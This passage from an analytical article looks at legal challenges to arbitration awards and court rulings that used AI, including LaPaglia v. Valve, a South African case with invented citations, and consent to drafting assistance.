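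Courts elsewhere have similar grounds for annulment. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Quebec provision closely mirrors the New York Convention and a United Nations model law on which many countries base their arbitration statutes. In England, according to Mayer Brown, a challenger must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity. Under that test, the health authority could have used the Court of Appeal's notice decision to argue that the outcome would have been the same. In France, a court could annul an award if AI had in effect replaced the arbitrator, because the arbitrator would not have carried out the task the parties assigned.

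Sheehan suggested that an ordinary appeal might have ended differently, because a court that can review the merits may uphold a correct decision despite a procedural breach. Parties who give up appeals to make an award final may therefore lose a correct award over invented citations, because the court has no power to uphold it on the merits.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, an online store owned by Valve. Steam's terms required disputes to go to "a neutral arbitrator", who had to give a written decision with reasons. LaPaglia claimed that Valve's violations of competition law had cost him about $3,267 in higher prices. An arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024, and rejected them all in January 2025. This was an ordinary arbitration, held before the association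 launched its AI Arbitrator.

LaPaglia asked a federal court to vacate the award, arguing among other things that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, his lawyer, Morrow (2025), wrote that the arbitrator had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. Morrow also wrote that the 29-page award came 15 days after the last brief, with Christmas and New Year in between, and contained facts that neither side had presented, including a statement that Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, had succeeded with horror elements. According to the petition, when a law clerk asked ChatGPT about the paragraph containing that statement, it answered that an AI had probably written it.

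ChatGPT's opinion about whether AI wrote an award is weak evidence without a known error rate. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 awards, and a detector flags 90% of those and 30% of the 900 that people wrote. It would flag 90 awards correctly and 270 wrongly, so a flagged award would have only a 25% chance of being AI-written.

The facts from outside the record are better evidence that something went wrong, but a person can also pick up a dubious fact from memory or a web search. LaPaglia might have had a better argument if he had focused on those facts rather than on who or what wrote them. Mayer Brown describes an English case in which the court set aside an award because it rested on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness, an objection that works equally well against a careless human arbitrator.

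Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for submitting AI-fabricated citations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). Valve also said that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. The quotation seems to come from a note printed alongside the case.

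Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding the question of AI. The Federal Arbitration Act does not itself give federal courts the power to hear a request to vacate an award. LaPaglia's federal claims in the arbitration did not give the court jurisdiction either, because it could look only at the request to vacate. He and Valve were from different states, which can also give a federal court jurisdiction, but only if more than $75,000 is at stake. LaPaglia had sought at most about $9,800 in damages in the arbitration, and the arbitrator awarded him nothing. The judge found no adequate basis for counting enough legal fees to bring the total above $75,000.

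According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award in June 2025. LaPaglia does not appear to have appealed or filed again. As of June 2026, the latest entry on Law360's case-tracking page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, was the December dismissal.

Under the same rule, if awards from the American Arbitration Association's AI service stay under $25,000, a losing party who challenges one will usually have to go to state court. A ruling there on the use of AI would not bind federal courts or the courts of other states.

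### Judges who cite invented cases

Courts have more ways to deal with a judge's AI mistakes, as in *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa. An acting judge had ruled that two children could stay at their private school while their father tried to appeal an earlier decision. The father challenged that ruling and, shortly before the hearing, filed a list of 11 discrepancies in the judgment, according to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*. The judgment gave the wrong citation for some real cases, combined passages from other cases in some quotations, and cited a nonexistent authority five times.

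Three appeal judges nevertheless let the children stay. One of them, Ingrid Opperman, wrote that an AI hallucination was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. Milo (2026) reports in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that she said a machine's decision would violate the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. She also sent her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers so it could investigate the acting judge.

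The appeal judges could consider for themselves whether the children should stay, so they could keep the outcome without relying on the faulty reasons. Osman's case went back to a new arbitrator because Sheehan could not do the same.

Judges can sometimes withdraw a faulty ruling, but arbitrators usually can't withdraw an award once it is final. In letters that US Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, explained that their staff had used AI in preparing faulty rulings that the judges had since withdrawn.

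Judges have also used AI openly. The Law Gazette describes an English family judge who had AI turn her full judgment into two simpler versions for parents with learning and cognitive difficulties. She had already decided the case, and all the parties agreed to the simpler versions.

### When the parties have agreed to assistance

An older South African case is a better guide to what consent can change, although the drafter was human. In 1999 Dario Milo, then a trainee lawyer, wrote the first draft of an arbitration award based on the arbitrator's views. The arbitrator restructured it and made substantive changes. The losing party learned of Milo's role from the arbitrator's detailed bill and went to court, claiming that the arbitrator had delegated his decision.

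The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award. The parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work, and the court held that this could include drafting under the arbitrator's direction. But it said that an assistant may never take over the decision, and that a court must ask whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment.

Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* argues that parties may agree to entrust part or even all of a decision to AI, and that a court would then have very little room to annul the award. This seems right when AI drafts and a person decides. The argument is weaker when AI decides alone, because some countries require a human arbitrator whatever the parties want.

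The ground that succeeded in Quebec applies when the procedure the parties agreed on was not followed. If that procedure includes an AI draft and a review by the arbitrator, the loser can hardly object to the draft, but can object if the arbitrator skipped the review. For example, if the software fault that the American Arbitration Association fixed in July 2026 had let an arbitrator skip required feedback in a real case, the loser could have argued that the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure.

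The parties would have difficulty finding out, because the association charges a flat fee and doesn't show them the AI's draft. Milo's opponent had an itemised bill.

Milo, writing in late September 2026, describes the association's service but mentions no challenge to its awards. There also seem to be no reported court rulings on awards from any AI service that both parties chose. Because so few cases are known, this absence is weak evidence that such awards are sound.

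### Mistakes that never reach a court

Invented citations are unusually easy to catch because anyone with a legal database can look them up. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, Simson (2026) asks how a party could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious errors. Jeffrey Hamera, an arbitration lawyer, told her that the Quebec arbitrator's failure to check his citations was "a little behind the curve" and made the case something of an anomaly.

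Suppose arbitrators secretly use AI and it leads them to the wrong result in 50 awards, five of which also cite a case the AI invented. The losing parties may catch those five. In the other 45, the AI might have misread a real case or overlooked a page of evidence, and a court would rarely correct either mistake even if the loser noticed it. Better software that stopped inventing cases would remove the visible errors, but those 45 awards would still be wrong.

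Confidentiality hides other cases. Most commercial awards become public only if someone goes to court, and a winner has no reason to report that the award cites a fictitious case. Losers may also decide that a challenge costs too much. Osman had more than a million dollars at stake, but a supplier that owes $24,000 might pay rather than challenge the award.

The number of challenges could also overstate the problem, because a losing party has a reason to suspect AI whether or not the arbitrator used it. In Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026), experts said AI was leading to more challenges to awards. The increase could come from more misuse or from losing parties using a new argument.

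A duty to disclose AI use might have prevented the Quebec annulment. Under a rule like California's, Osman could have looked up the five sources before the award and pointed out that they did not exist. But disclosure invites objections, and an arbitrator who checks the citations would probably never be caught ignoring the duty.

Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they use AI. Such a record would help most if a court could inspect it when a party had good reason to suspect that an arbitrator had delegated the decision to AI, but the secrecy of deliberations may prevent this. Sheehan relied on that secrecy as one reason arbitrators must not delegate their decisions, but it also makes delegation harder to prove.
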